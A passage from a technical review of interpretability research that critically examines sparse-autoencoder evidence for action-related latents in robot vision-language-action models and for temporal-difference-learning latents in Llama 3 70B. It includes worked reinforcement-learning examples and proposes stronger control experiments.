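| Place | No edit | Event-aligned | Window-mean | Task-mean | Random |
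|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 0 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, event-aligned latents mattered much more than latents that were merely very active, so the timing of a latent's activity helped identify influential ones. Three of the five latents accounted for nearly all of the drop.

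In π0.5's backbone, no ranking lowered the average success rate by more than three points at any layer. π0.5 still depends on its backbone, though. When Jin and colleagues zeroed 16 random latents together at layer 0, success on one suite fell from 97.8% to 8.0%. Doing the same at layer 16 had almost no effect. The action expert reads from every layer of the backbone, so a late edit changes little of what it receives.

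In the action expert, zeroing a single top latent from any of the three rankings usually ended nearly all success. The task-mean ranking uses no information about events, yet zeroing its latents was at least as damaging as zeroing the event-aligned ones. Jin and colleagues therefore interpret the collapse as broad sensitivity to changes in the action expert, not as evidence that its latents control particular events.

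### Why a collapse does not confirm a label

Suppose someone labels a latent "release" because its activity rises whenever the gripper opens. Later layers might also depend on a steady signal from that latent at every step. Zeroing it would then make the arm shake from the start, and the robot would never get as far as releasing anything. The success rate would fall to zero, just as it would if the robot did everything else correctly but could not open its gripper, so the success rate alone cannot confirm the label. The same caution applies when researchers ablate latents for temporal difference errors in Llama 3 70B and measure its performance.

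Comparing the latent with random latents doesn't fully solve this problem. Because ablation subtracts *zd*, zeroing a very active latent changes the activation more than zeroing a weak one. A ranking can therefore beat random selection just because ablating its top latents changes the activation more.

Jin and colleagues tested this by reducing the top event-aligned latent to 60% of its value, measuring the length of the resulting change at each step, and applying changes of the same length along other directions. At layer 17 of π0.5's action expert, success was 99.0% without an edit, 77.0% with the latent reduced, 79.5% with a change along a principal component, and 89.0% with a change along a random direction. Much of the damage therefore did not depend on the SAE's direction. In OpenVLA, neither reducing the latent nor changing the other directions had a clear effect, so it remains unclear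 how much of the 19-point drop from full ablation was due to the size of the change.

They also suppressed latents selected for events in one task while the model performed a different task. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 points on the original task and 17.3 on the other. In π0.5's action expert, where they reduced the latents to 70% of their values, success fell by 24.0 and 26.9 points. The latents were not specific to a task, but they could be specific to an action, since most of the tasks involve grasping and releasing something.

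Ablating the latent as the gripper is about to open would test the "release" label. If the label is correct, the gripper should stay closed, while the approach and the grasp remain intact. The same ablation should have little effect on a task that requires no release, such as turning on a stove. An equally large change to the activations in another direction should not keep the gripper closed.

Jin and colleagues varied the timing of ablations in π0.5's action expert, using starting positions from which the unedited model succeeded. The success rate was 16.7% when they zeroed a latent throughout the rollout, 71.1% when they zeroed it only for the last 30 steps, and 58.3% when they zeroed it for 30 earlier steps, chosen because the latent was especially active then. They did not center either period on the latent's event. The results show that duration matters, but they do not test whether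 a latent controls its event.

### Tests of specific control

Changing how a robot performs a task while it still succeeds is better evidence of control than making the robot fail. Jin and colleagues multiplied latents in π0.5's action expert by 1.5 and measured how high the arm lifted a bowl. One latent raised the lift by 6.1 cm and another, on a different task, by 7.2 cm, and every rollout succeeded. However, the first latent came from the random group, so finding it did not require the event-aligned ranking.

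A follow-up with another SAE and new starting positions gave a smaller effect. Amplifying an event-aligned latent raised the bowl 0.9 cm higher than making no edit, and 2.2 cm higher than amplifying a random latent. A second latent, tested on a milk carton, did no better than a random one. When the instruction did not involve moving objects, amplifying the first latent did not increase the lift. The latent could adjust a movement π0.5 was already making, but there was no sign that it could start one.

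Grant and colleagues found stronger evidence of specific control in π0.5's backbone. When they replaced the instruction with filler words, the robot completed the intended task in only 12 of 150 rollouts. They then added a direction calculated from the difference between the activations for the real instruction and those for the filler. Adding it at layer 2 raised the number of successful rollouts to 113, compared with 6 for a random direction of the same length and 2 for a direction from another task. General disruption could not produce this result, because the robot had to carry out one particular task.

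At layer 5, a direction built from 32 SAE latents preserved much of this effect, leading to 64 successes compared with 74 for the full direction. Zeroing single latents in the same backbone had barely affected success, but that did not mean the latents were useless for control. Because the 32 latents were tested together, this result cannot confirm the label of any one of them.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar test on the VLA model MolmoAct2. The SAEs were trained on about 52 million activations, compared with 500,000 for each of Grant and colleagues' SAEs. The researchers placed two objects at opposite ends of a table and told the model to pick up one. They searched for the smallest set of latents that would redirect its reach to the other object, then tested the same latents on new scenes.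 At layer 23, a single SAE latent reproduced 98.2% of the effect of copying over the whole activation.

The researchers tried an alternative to the SAE in which each feature is a block of three numbers instead of one. They argue that blocks suit quantities that vary in several dimensions, such as the gripper's position. For edits to the object's name in the instruction, the blocks reproduced 83.8% of the effect with 2.15 features on average, and the SAE reproduced 81.9% with 3.5. But because each block contains three numbers, the blocks used about 6.5 numbers and the SAE used 3.5. For edits to the image, the SAE reproduced more of the effect (97.3% against 84.6%) and again used fewer numbers.

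These scores measure the model's first predicted movements, not completed tasks. They are still much more specific than a fall in success rate, because the edit has to send the arm toward one particular object. The search chose latents for their effect on the reach, so a remaining test is to label latents from their activity alone and predict which will redirect the arm.

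## Temporal difference errors in Llama 3 70B on tasks with rewards

In the robot experiments, researchers inferred what a latent represented from the robot's movements, and many of the labels remained uncertain. Reinforcement learning theory allows a stricter check because it has a formula for the temporal difference (TD) error, the signal many reinforcement learning programs learn from. The TD error should rise and fall in a particular way as an agent learns, and researchers can compare a latent with it at every step. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum et al., 2025) applies this check to Llama 3 70B, an open language model that Meta trained to predict text. The researchers put simple games in the model's prompt and looked for latents that follow the TD error.

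### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward (a number, which can be negative) and arrives in a new state. An episode is one play of the game from start to finish, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

The reward for an action may come only later, so agents add up future rewards, usually with a discount. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, 9 points one step from now are worth 8.91 points now. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy.

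The agent has to estimate Q-values from experience. It could wait for each episode to end and compare the total reward with its estimate. TD methods, for which Sutton (1988) gave the first formal results, correct the estimate after every step instead. They use the agent's own estimate for the next state in place of the rewards still to come. In Q-learning, the TD method that Demircan and colleagues used, the TD error δ and the update are:

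δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions available there, and α is the learning rate. A positive error means the step turned out better than predicted.

Demircan and colleagues' first game, the Two-Step Task, is small enough to work through by hand. The player chooses Left or Right and sees an apple or an orange, but earns no points. A second choice of Left or Right earns points and ends the episode. Suppose an agent picks Left and then Right in two episodes and gets 9 points each time. Its Q-values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99. The last column shows a myopic learner, which has a discount factor of 0 and so learns only from the immediate reward.

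| Episode | Choice | Reward | TD error | New Q-value | Myopic learner's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left at the start | 0 | 0.99 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Right at the apple | 9 | 9 − 0 = 9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 2 | Left at the start | 0 | 0.99 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.891 | 0.0891 | 0 |
| 2 | Right at the apple | 9 | 9 − 0.9 = 8.1 | 1.71 | 8.1 |

The two learners differ only at the first choice. In the second episode, Left still earns nothing, but it leads to the apple, for which the Q-learner now has a positive estimate. This gives the Q-learner an error of 0.891 at the first choice, which raises its estimate for Left. The myopic learner's error there stays at 0 in every episode, so it never learns to prefer Left. If the Q-learner kept making the same choices, its first-step error would rise to about 3.5 around the tenth episode and then shrink as its estimate for Left approached 8.91. Its second-step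 error would shrink from the beginning. A first-step error that grows before it shrinks is therefore much better evidence of TD learning than a reaction to points.

Llama's weights stay fixed while it plays, so anything it learns has to come from processing the prompt. Transformers can do TD learning this way in principle. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2025) reports that simplified transformers learned such methods when trained on reinforcement learning problems. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes weights that make each layer perform one round of TD updates on all the steps in the prompt at once. On the two episodes above, with the same learning rate, the first layer would raise the estimated value of the apple state from 0 to 1.8. The second layer would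 then raise the value of the starting state to about 0.36.

*Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) extends this work to softmax attention, which ordinary language models use. All these networks had weights chosen or trained for reinforcement learning, so the results show that a transformer could do TD learning, but not that a model trained on text does.

### How Llama played

The prompt contained the sentence "You are an optimal reinforcement learning agent" and an instruction to get as many points as possible. It then listed the episodes so far in plain sentences, with each choice, the fruit that followed and the points. The same choices always led to the same fruit and points. Llama played 100 separate runs of 30 episodes. In the first seven episodes of each run, the researchers made random choices to give Llama some experience of every option. After that, they sampled each choice from Llama's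 probabilities for the two actions.

Llama 3 70B earned significantly more reward than chance and often found the best policy. Llama 3 8B did no better than chance, so Demircan and colleagues infer that the ability emerges with scale.

To find out how Llama was choosing, they fitted several simple learners to its choices and compared the negative log-likelihood of each. This is the sum of −ln *p* over all choices, where *p* is the probability the learner gave to Llama's choice, so lower is better. Q-learning scored 2,729 and the myopic learner 2,864. A third model, which repeated the most common past choice in the same state, scored 5,745, worse than guessing.

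Q-learning's advantage over the myopic learner is statistically clear (a paired test over the 100 runs gave *p* = 0.001) but modest. Llama made 4,600 choices of its own, so a difference of 135 means Q-learning gave the typical choice a probability at most about 3% higher. The test result (*t* = 3.40) also implies that the average advantage was only about a third of its standard deviation across runs. If the differences followed a normal distribution, the myopic learner would have fitted better in more than a third of the runs. A small gap is expected because the two learners treat the second choice alike. Still, the behaviour alone is weak evidence against other explanations.

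### The latent in block 34

Demircan and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the residual stream after each of Llama's 80 blocks. They saved activations at the word "pick", just before each choice. The result of the choice is not yet in Llama's context at that point, so a latent can reflect only errors from earlier steps.

Each SAE learned from 18,000 activations, one for each of the 60 choices in 100 runs of each of three versions of the game. In the second version the points changed halfway through, and in the third the choices began to lead to different fruit. The researchers included these two versions because sudden changes cause large TD errors, which should make a latent for TD errors easier to find.

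They then correlated the latents with the TD errors of the fitted Q-learner. A latent in block 34 matched best, with a correlation of 0.58. In plots of six runs of each version, the latent jumped when the points or the transitions changed, much as the TD error did. Other latents followed Q-values or immediate rewards, and these matches improved gradually over the blocks.

A correlation of 0.58 means that the TD error accounts for about a third of the latent's variance, but this was the highest of many correlations. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, or 1.3 million over the 80 blocks, but only a few dozen per block ever changed their value on the game. (Demircan and colleagues call this count L0, although it covers the whole dataset rather than a single input.) The search therefore covered perhaps 2,400 latents. Even if each run counted as only one independent observation, the best of 2,400 unrelated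 latents would typically reach about 0.35. Chance alone therefore probably doesn't explain the match, though selecting the highest value probably makes 0.58 an overestimate. Measuring the same latent on new runs would correct for this.

The researchers also changed their target variable by averaging the TD error over the last four steps. They chose four because it gave a good fit to both Llama's behaviour and its activations. Without averaging, a latent that only distinguished first choices from second ones could correlate with the TD error, because the error is often larger when points arrive. In the worked example, the correlation between the four errors and the four rewards is 0.99. Any four consecutive steps contain two first and two second choices, so averaging removes most of this pattern. But it also mixes the reaction to points with the first-step error, which is what sets TD learning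 apart. Comparing the latent with unaveraged errors at first choices alone would be a better test.

The latent might also track surprise of any kind. A TD error has a sign, so it should fall when a result is disappointing, whereas surprise rises for good and bad results alike. An SAE latent with a ReLU can't go below zero, so to represent a negative error it would need to be moderately active when nothing unexpected happened and less active after a disappointment. The versions with altered points and altered transitions could help distinguish TD errors from surprise. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, an animal study, changed rewards and transitions independently to separate predictions about states from predictions about rewards. Demircan and colleagues compared their latents with a surprise signal only in a later experiment, where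 Llama learned a graph without rewards.

The SAE may also not have isolated a single feature, because only a few dozen latents varied. Those latents had to represent everything that changed across 18,000 activations, including the fruit, the last choice, the points and the length of the prompt. One of them could easily combine TD error with something else, such as whether the last episode had gone well. A probe trained on whole activations, like the one for TD errors in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026), could show how much information about TD error this single latent missed.

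Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that their SAEs are specific to each task. They trained each SAE on little more than one activation per latent, all from a single game. They trained new SAEs and selected new latents for the grid-world task described below. The results don't show that the TD latents from the two tasks point in the same direction in Llama's activations. The evidence is therefore stronger for a direction related to TD error in each task than for one general TD feature that Llama uses whenever it learns from rewards. Comparing the latents' directions, or using the Two-Step SAE on grid-world activations, would test for a general feature.

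### Switching the latent off

Demircan and colleagues tested whether Llama used the latent by setting it to zero in the SAE and replacing the activation in block 34 with the resulting reconstruction before each choice. Llama then earned significantly fewer points, and its choices were less like a Q-learner's. When they did the same, as a control, with the latent in that block whose correlation with the TD error was lowest, the Q-learner predicted Llama's choices no worse than before.

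The control ablation also used the reconstruction, but only removing the TD latent made the choices less like a Q-learner's. The reconstruction itself is therefore unlikely to have done the damage, although it did in OpenVLA.

However, ablating the latent least correlated with TD error is a weak control for the size of the change, a problem that also arose in π0.5's action expert. That latent may well be close to zero most of the time, so ablating it would hardly alter the activation. The result could then mean only that a large change in block 34 hurts Llama's play and a small one does not. A stronger control would ablate a latent that is just as active as the TD latent but tracks something else, or add a random vector of the same length as the change from ablating the TD latent.

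As with the robots, worse performance cannot confirm the latent's label. It would be more informative to raise the latent just after one particular choice. If the latent represents "better than expected", Llama should make that choice more often the next time it is in the same state, and lowering the latent should have the opposite effect. General disruption would be unlikely to shift Llama's choices in both directions.

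Demircan and colleagues also multiplied the latent by −10, which made latents in later blocks much less correlated with both Q-values and TD errors. One would expect this if later blocks used the TD error to compute Q-values. But reversing a latent and making it ten times as strong pushes Llama's activations far outside their normal range, and might damage whatever later blocks represent. It would help to know whether latents for the current fruit, which has nothing to do with TD error, remained intact after the same change.

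### Predicting another agent's moves

The second task had more states and asked Llama to predict an agent's moves instead of choosing its own. Demircan and colleagues trained 50 Q-learning agents to walk from a fixed start to a fixed goal on a 5-by-5 grid. Reaching the goal earned +1 and ended the episode, and every other move earned -1. Each agent moved at random less and less often over its first 15 episodes, then always took the move with the highest Q-value. Llama read the agent's positions, moves and rewards as text and predicted the next move.

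Llama's predictions improved as the record grew longer, which could be because it was only learning to continue the sequence of moves. To check whether it used the rewards, the researchers kept the moves the same but replaced each reward with a random +1 or −1. Llama predicted the moves better with the true rewards than with the random ones.

Two further controls make the role of rewards less clear. Removing the rewards from the text made no difference while the agents were exploring, but made Llama's later predictions worse, by at most about 0.07 in probability. Swapping the plus and minus signs also made the predictions worse, but by less. If Llama treated the numbers purely as good and bad outcomes, swapping the signs should have been very misleading, since it made the goal the only square with a penalty. Llama may have used the numbers partly to locate the goal, which it could still do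 with the signs swapped but not with the rewards removed.

Correlations were higher in this task. The researchers found latents in several blocks from block 40 onwards that had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the agents' TD errors. They ablated four of these together, each in a different block, to get a stronger effect on behaviour. Llama became significantly worse at predicting the agents' moves, and later latents matched Q-values and TD errors less closely. Ablating the least correlated latents in the same blocks changed Llama's predictions very little, but this control has the same weakness as the one in the Two-Step Task. Because the four TD latents were ablated together, the effect also cannot be attributed to any one of them.

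The higher correlations do not necessarily mean that the latents are better matches. For this task, Demircan and colleagues averaged the TD error over the agent's entire history, which smooths the signal. Two slowly changing signals often correlate even when they are unrelated.

Neuroscientists have argued about this problem for years. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random and compared them with the estimated values of two actions in an unrelated learning task. A standard analysis classified 42% of these neurons as representing the value of an action. Without drift, it classified slightly under 10% that way. They limited their criticism to action values and did not extend it to reward prediction errors. An ordinary prediction error can change abruptly between trials, but one averaged over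 a long history drifts much like an action value.

Demircan and colleagues partly controlled for slow drift by also correlating the latents with the Q-values and TD errors of an agent trained on random rewards. These signals came from the same moves, but in most blocks the latents correlated less strongly with them than with the signals of the agent that had produced the moves. Slow drift alone would not favour either set of signals. However, the true TD errors shrink as the agent learns, while those from random rewards need not, so a latent that changed steadily with prompt length could still match the true errors better.

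A test from the neuroscience debate could separate these possibilities. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* describes comparing neural activity in one session with behaviour from other sessions. For Llama, researchers could correlate a latent's activity in one run with the TD errors from the other 49. The latent would be tracking how far the run had progressed if the correlation stayed near 0.75, and responding to events in that run if it fell sharply.

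### Copying the best episode

A reviewer of the paper proposed a simpler explanation that needs no TD errors. Llama might find the past episode with the highest total reward and repeat what the player did there. Demircan and colleagues turned this into a look-up model. In each state, it gives a score of 1 to the action taken there in the best episode and 0 to the others, then converts the scores into probabilities. A temperature, fitted to Llama's behaviour, sets how much more likely the higher-scoring action is. If the best episode so far was Left then Right, for 9 points, a look-up model with a temperature of 0.5 would choose Left at the start and Right at the apple with a probability of 88% each.

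In the Two-Step Task, Q-learning fitted Llama's choices better than the look-up model did, but in the 5-by-5 grid the look-up model's predictions were very similar to Llama's. All the agents in the grid started from the same square and soon settled on one route, so repeating the best route predicted their moves very well.

The researchers therefore made a harder version, with a 7-by-7 grid and a random starting square in every episode. Llama still learned to predict the agents' moves, while the look-up model stayed near chance. The researchers also looked separately at squares that an agent had passed through earlier after starting somewhere else. On these squares, the look-up model performed at chance, while Llama gave the right moves a much higher probability, about the same as a Q-learning agent that occasionally explores. In both grids, the SAE latents correlated more strongly with Q-values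 than with the look-up model's scores, and the difference was larger in the bigger grid.

This is convincing evidence against the look-up model as the reviewer described it, but the new grid makes that model fail for a reason that has little to do with TD learning. Once an episode starts next to the goal, it becomes the best episode, with a total of +1, and it contains a single move. From then on, the look-up model can look up a move in only one of the 48 squares where a move is possible.

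Other kinds of copying would still work after the change. Llama could look for the last time the agent was in the same square and predict the same move again. A trained Q-learning agent rarely changes its move in a given square, so this would work wherever the episode started. This strategy also doesn't need rewards. Llama did predict better with rewards, so it can't be the whole explanation, but the gain in the 5-by-5 grid was small.

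Llama could also use what it knows about maps. The text gives each position as a pair of coordinates, and the goal is where past episodes ended. Moving toward the goal is correct even from squares the agent has never visited, and a language model probably doesn't need TD learning to know that going up changes one coordinate. Replacing the coordinates with arbitrary words would remove this shortcut, so Llama would have to learn from the agent's experience.

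### Planning instead of TD learning

Planning is a more serious alternative explanation to Q-learning in the Two-Step Task. Psychologists distinguish model-free learning, such as Q-learning, in which an agent adjusts the value of an action directly from its results, from model-based learning, in which the agent remembers where each action leads and works out the consequences before choosing. An agent that remembers that Left leads to the apple, and that Right at the apple earns 9 points, can pick Left without passing value back to the first choice.

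The original two-step task was designed to distinguish model-free learning from planning. As *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes it, each first choice leads to its usual second state 70% of the time and to the other state 30% of the time. Suppose a player picks Left, lands in the state that usually follows Right, and gets a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick Left again, while a planner becomes more likely to pick Right, because Right leads to the rewarded state more often.

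Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, ran this test on an earlier language model, in 200 simulated games of 20 rounds. GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its first choice when a rare transition led to a reward, and more likely to repeat it when a rare transition did not. Both are signs of planning, but Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed that some model-free strategies can produce the same pattern. One such strategy learns a fixed rule that maps where the last reward appeared to the next choice. The result still makes planning an obvious candidate for Llama.

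Demircan and colleagues removed the task's rare transitions, which are the main way to tell a planner from a Q-learner, and they did not fit a planner to Llama's choices in this task. Their third version of the task, in which the transitions change halfway through, could still separate the two. Suppose the apple's best choice gives a reward of 9 and the orange's gives 6, and an agent has fully learned both, so that its Q-values are 8.91 for Left and 5.94 for Right. Then the transitions swap, and Left leads to the orange. The Q-learner's error is 0.99 × 6 − 8.91 = −2.97, which lowers its value for Left only to about 8.61, so it still prefers Left. A planner that has noticed the swap can switch to Right in the next episode. Fitting both kinds of learner to Llama's choices just after the change would show which it resembled.

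The TD latent does not settle this, because planners can use prediction errors too. Akam and colleagues simulated a planner that planned only at its first choice and learned the value of its second choices from the difference between received and expected reward. A latent that responded to unexpected points would fit that planner as well as it fits a Q-learner, which is another reason to look at first choices separately.

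Llama may also do something that matches neither description. *From Memories to Maps* (Fang, 2025) trained a transformer on planning tasks modelled on rodent experiments. The transformer stored partial calculations at earlier positions in its input and retrieved them when it had to choose. This strategy could not be interpreted as standard model-free learning or standard planning. Such a network could contain signals that correlate with TD errors without performing the Q-learning update.

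### The same search in Gemma and Qwen

Demircan and colleagues repeated most of their analyses on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. In the grid world, the results closely matched Llama's, so the pattern is not specific to Llama or its training text. Both models learned to predict the agents' moves, did better with true rewards than with random ones, and had latents that correlated more strongly with the agents' Q-values and TD errors than with the alternatives.

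In the Two-Step Task, neither model played as well as Llama, and the fitted learners predicted their choices less accurately than Llama's. Qwen is slightly larger than the Llama model that succeeded, which complicates the idea that the ability comes with scale.

Even so, the best SAE latents in Gemma and Qwen correlated with TD errors about as well as Llama's did. Gemma and Qwen might calculate TD errors without acting on them, or the correlations might come mostly from the text of the game. All three models receive the same kinds of rewards and changes, and any model that tracks these may have latents that resemble a TD error, whether or not it learns by Q-learning. Either way, a high correlation in this task does not predict how a model plays, so the case that Llama uses TD errors depends on the ablations. The replications on Gemma and Qwen cover behaviour and correlations but not ablations,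 so the ablation evidence comes only from Llama.

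## Learning a graph without rewards

The prompts for both the Two-Step Task and the grid world mentioned points, so latents that seemed to track TD errors could have been reacting to the points themselves. TD learning can also work without rewards, because an agent can use the same kind of update to learn which states it is likely to visit. In their third experiment, Demircan and colleagues left rewards out and tested whether Llama learns a graph this way.

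### Predicting visits instead of points

The successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993, is a table with a row and a column for every state. The entry M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s, with a visit *t* steps after the start weighted by γᵗ. The start counts as one visit to s.

The TD update replaces the reward with 1ₛ, a list that has a 1 for the current state and a 0 for every other state:

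δ = 1ₛ + γM(s′, :) − M(s, :)

M(s, :) ← M(s, :) + αδ

M(s, :) is the whole row for s, so the error is a list with one number per state. Suppose three states form a line, A–B–C. The agent always moves from A or C to B, and from B it moves to A or C with equal probability. Every entry in the table starts at 0, and the discount factor and learning rate are both 0.5.

| Move | TD error for A, B, C | New row for the state it left |
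|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1, 0, 0 | A: 0.5, 0, 0 |
| B to C | 0, 1, 0 | B: 0, 0.5, 0 |
| C to B | 0, 0.25, 1 | C: 0, 0.13, 0.5 |
| B to A | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | B: 0.13, 0.75, 0 |
| A to B | 0.56, 0.38, 0 | A: 0.78, 0.19, 0 |

The first two moves took the agent from A to C, but after five moves the A row still has a 0 for C. The next move from B to C will put a positive number for C in the B row, and a later move from A to B will add a fraction of that number to the A row. Predictions travel backward one step at a time, as values did in the Two-Step Task. With enough experience and a shrinking learning rate, the rows approach (1.17, 0.67, 0.17) for A, (0.33, 1.33, 0.33) for B and (0.17, 0.67, 1.17) for C.

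A simpler learner could count how often one state follows another. This gives the transition matrix T, which holds the probability of each next state. Its rows for A and C are both (0, 1, 0), because both states lead to B. In the successor representation these rows differ, and the entry from A to C is above 0 because the agent can reach C in two steps.

### A random walk through 15 words

Demircan and colleagues used a graph of 15 nodes in three communities of five. Each node has four neighbours, all in its own community, except that two bottleneck nodes in each community have one neighbour in another community. The researchers named the nodes after random objects, such as "cake" and "horse", and assigned new names in each of 20 runs. They asked Llama for the next object in a sequence and then listed 401 words from a random walk on the graph, separated by commas. They recorded Llama's activations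 at the commas, so the token was the same every time.

The walk chooses among four neighbours at random, so no predictor can average more than 25% accuracy. Llama reached this ceiling after about 100 transitions and averaged 24.3%, so about 97% of its predictions were neighbours of the current word. A model could reach 25% without learning the graph's structure by always predicting the word before the current one, which is a neighbour because the walk can turn back.

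Demircan and colleagues also measured how much the activations differed between each pair of nodes. They then used multidimensional scaling, which places points on a plane so that their distances match these differences as closely as possible. Over the blocks, the layout became increasingly like that of the successor representation, with the three communities in separate groups. The published plot shows one of the runs.

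From about block 20, a linear classifier could also tell bottleneck nodes from the others. It was trained on 19 runs and tested on the remaining one, so it could not rely on the words themselves. Llama doesn't need this information to predict the next word, so this result is better evidence of a map than Llama's prediction accuracy is. However, a walk can enter a community only through a bottleneck, so a signal that a word has not appeared for a while would help the classifier even if Llama had no map.

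### Visits or transitions

To find out how Llama represented the graph, the researchers trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on each block and compared the latents with two learners. One learned the successor representation by TD updates, and the other counted transitions. For each node, they found the latent that correlated best with that node's column in each learner's table, then averaged these correlations across nodes. The highest average in any block was 0.62 for the successor representation and 0.49 for the transition matrix. They did the same for the learners' error signals. The average reached 0.60 for the TD error and 0.18 for surprise, which is high when the next word is unlikely according to the transition counts.

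The first comparison favours the successor representation for a reason unrelated to TD learning. Suppose a latent is 1 when the current word is "cake" and 0 otherwise, so it contains no information about the graph. On this graph, its correlation would be 0.59 with the "cake" column of the fully learned successor representation and −0.16 with the same column of the transition matrix. This is because the successor representation counts the current word as a visit, while in the transition matrix no word follows itself. Too few latents varied in each block for each object name to have its own, but a latent that partly separated one word from the other 14 would also favour the successor representation. The comparison would be fairer after removing whatever the current word alone predicts.

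Demircan and colleagues also compared the learners with Llama's whole activations, without an SAE, using centred kernel alignment. This gives a score from 0 to 1, which is higher when steps with similar activations in Llama also have similar rows in a learner's table. The successor representation again scored higher than the transition matrix, and the TD error scored higher than surprise, so the result doesn't depend on the SAEs or on picking the best of many latents. But the signals were the same as before, so this check can't correct for differences in what they contain.

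The results were similar in Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, where the communities emerged over the blocks and latents correlated strongly with the successor representation. Both models had done worse than Llama on the Two-Step Task, so producing the graph layout does not seem to depend on being good at learning from rewards.

### Switching off a latent in block 64

The latent that best matched the TD error was in block 64. When Demircan and colleagues set it to zero, Llama's accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%, which means the share of its predictions that were neighbours fell from 97% to about 76%. The ablation also distorted the community layout in block 65 and made latents in later blocks match the successor representation less closely. Correlations with the TD error fell too, but recovered within a few blocks.

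The recovery shows that the latent was not the only source of this signal. Other latents may have carried it past block 64, or later blocks may have recomputed it from the text. The recovery also makes the drop in the successor representation harder to explain. If later blocks used TD errors to build that representation, it should have improved once the TD errors came back, though the 15 blocks after block 64 may have been too few for this to happen. Alternatively, the latent's direction may have carried information about the communities, in which case removing it would have damaged the map directly. The distortion in the next block fits this explanation well.

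The latent also comes too late to have created the map, because the classifier could already identify bottlenecks 40 blocks earlier. TD latents in earlier blocks might have created it, but the researchers did not ablate any of them in this task. They also describe no control ablation for it, so some of the fall in accuracy could come from replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction.

### The same table by another route

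Even a perfect match with the successor representation would not show how Llama had learned it. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, describe several ways for an agent to arrive at the same table. It can use TD updates after each step, or apply such updates to remembered steps while it is idle. It can also count transitions and calculate the table from the counts:

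M = (I − γT)⁻¹ = I + γT + γ²T² + …

Here I is the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Each term in the sum gives the discounted chance of being in each state after one more step than the term before it. In the three-state example, the first three terms for A are (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.5, 0) and (0.125, 0, 0.125), which add up to (1.125, 0.5, 0.125). The full sum is the row that TD learning approaches, but calculating it this way doesn't use a TD error.

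The counting learner in Demircan and colleagues' comparison represented only single transitions (T). Its lower correlation is evidence against that kind of model, but not against one that counts transitions and then combines them over several steps.

The case for TD learning therefore depends on the TD error, which an agent that calculates its table from counts would not need. The correlation of 0.60 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the TD error is computed from the current state and two rows of the successor representation. A network that represented those for any other reason could easily have latents that correlate with the TD error.

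The comparison with surprise is also uneven. As in the grid world, Demircan and colleagues smoothed the TD error by averaging it over all the steps so far, which makes chance matches more likely, but they describe no such averaging for surprise. Their formula for surprise at a given word also depends on the next word, which Llama has not yet read at the comma. If the researchers paired the signals with the activations in this way, no latent could have tracked all of the surprise signal.

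Moves between communities would better separate TD error from surprise at the next word. From a bottleneck node, crossing to another community is exactly as likely as any other move, so once a learner knows the graph, the crossing is no more surprising than the other moves. But crossing greatly changes which words are likely over the next several steps, so it should cause an unusually large TD error. Demircan and colleagues could check whether the latent in block 64 responds more to crossings than to other moves from the same nodes.

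Russek and colleagues describe a test that separates the algorithms more directly. An agent learns a maze and then, while standing next to a new barrier, discovers that a passage has closed. In the three-state example, suppose the agent is at B when it finds that it can no longer reach C. TD updates begin to correct the B row, but the A row keeps predicting visits to C until the agent moves from A to B again. An agent that recalculates the table from its transition counts can correct both rows at once. A similar test for Llama would present a long walk, then a few short sequences showing that one link had changed, and then measure the latents at a word two steps away. If the predictions at that word were still the old ones, that would be good evidence for TD learning. Corrected predictions would be less decisive, because an agent that applies TD updates to remembered steps can also correct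 distant rows.

### Maps made by mixing neighbours

Other researchers have found maps of this kind in language models and explained them without TD errors. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B sequences of words from square grids, rings and hexagonal lattices. They averaged the activations for each word over the last 50 tokens and plotted the first two principal components. With enough text, the plot looked like the graph. When they put the days of the week in a scrambled order around a ring, the usual order still dominated the first two components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

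Park and colleagues measured the change with the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring nodes. The energy was lowest shortly before Llama's predictions began to improve quickly. They suggest that the model searches for a low-energy arrangement and then uses it to predict the next word.

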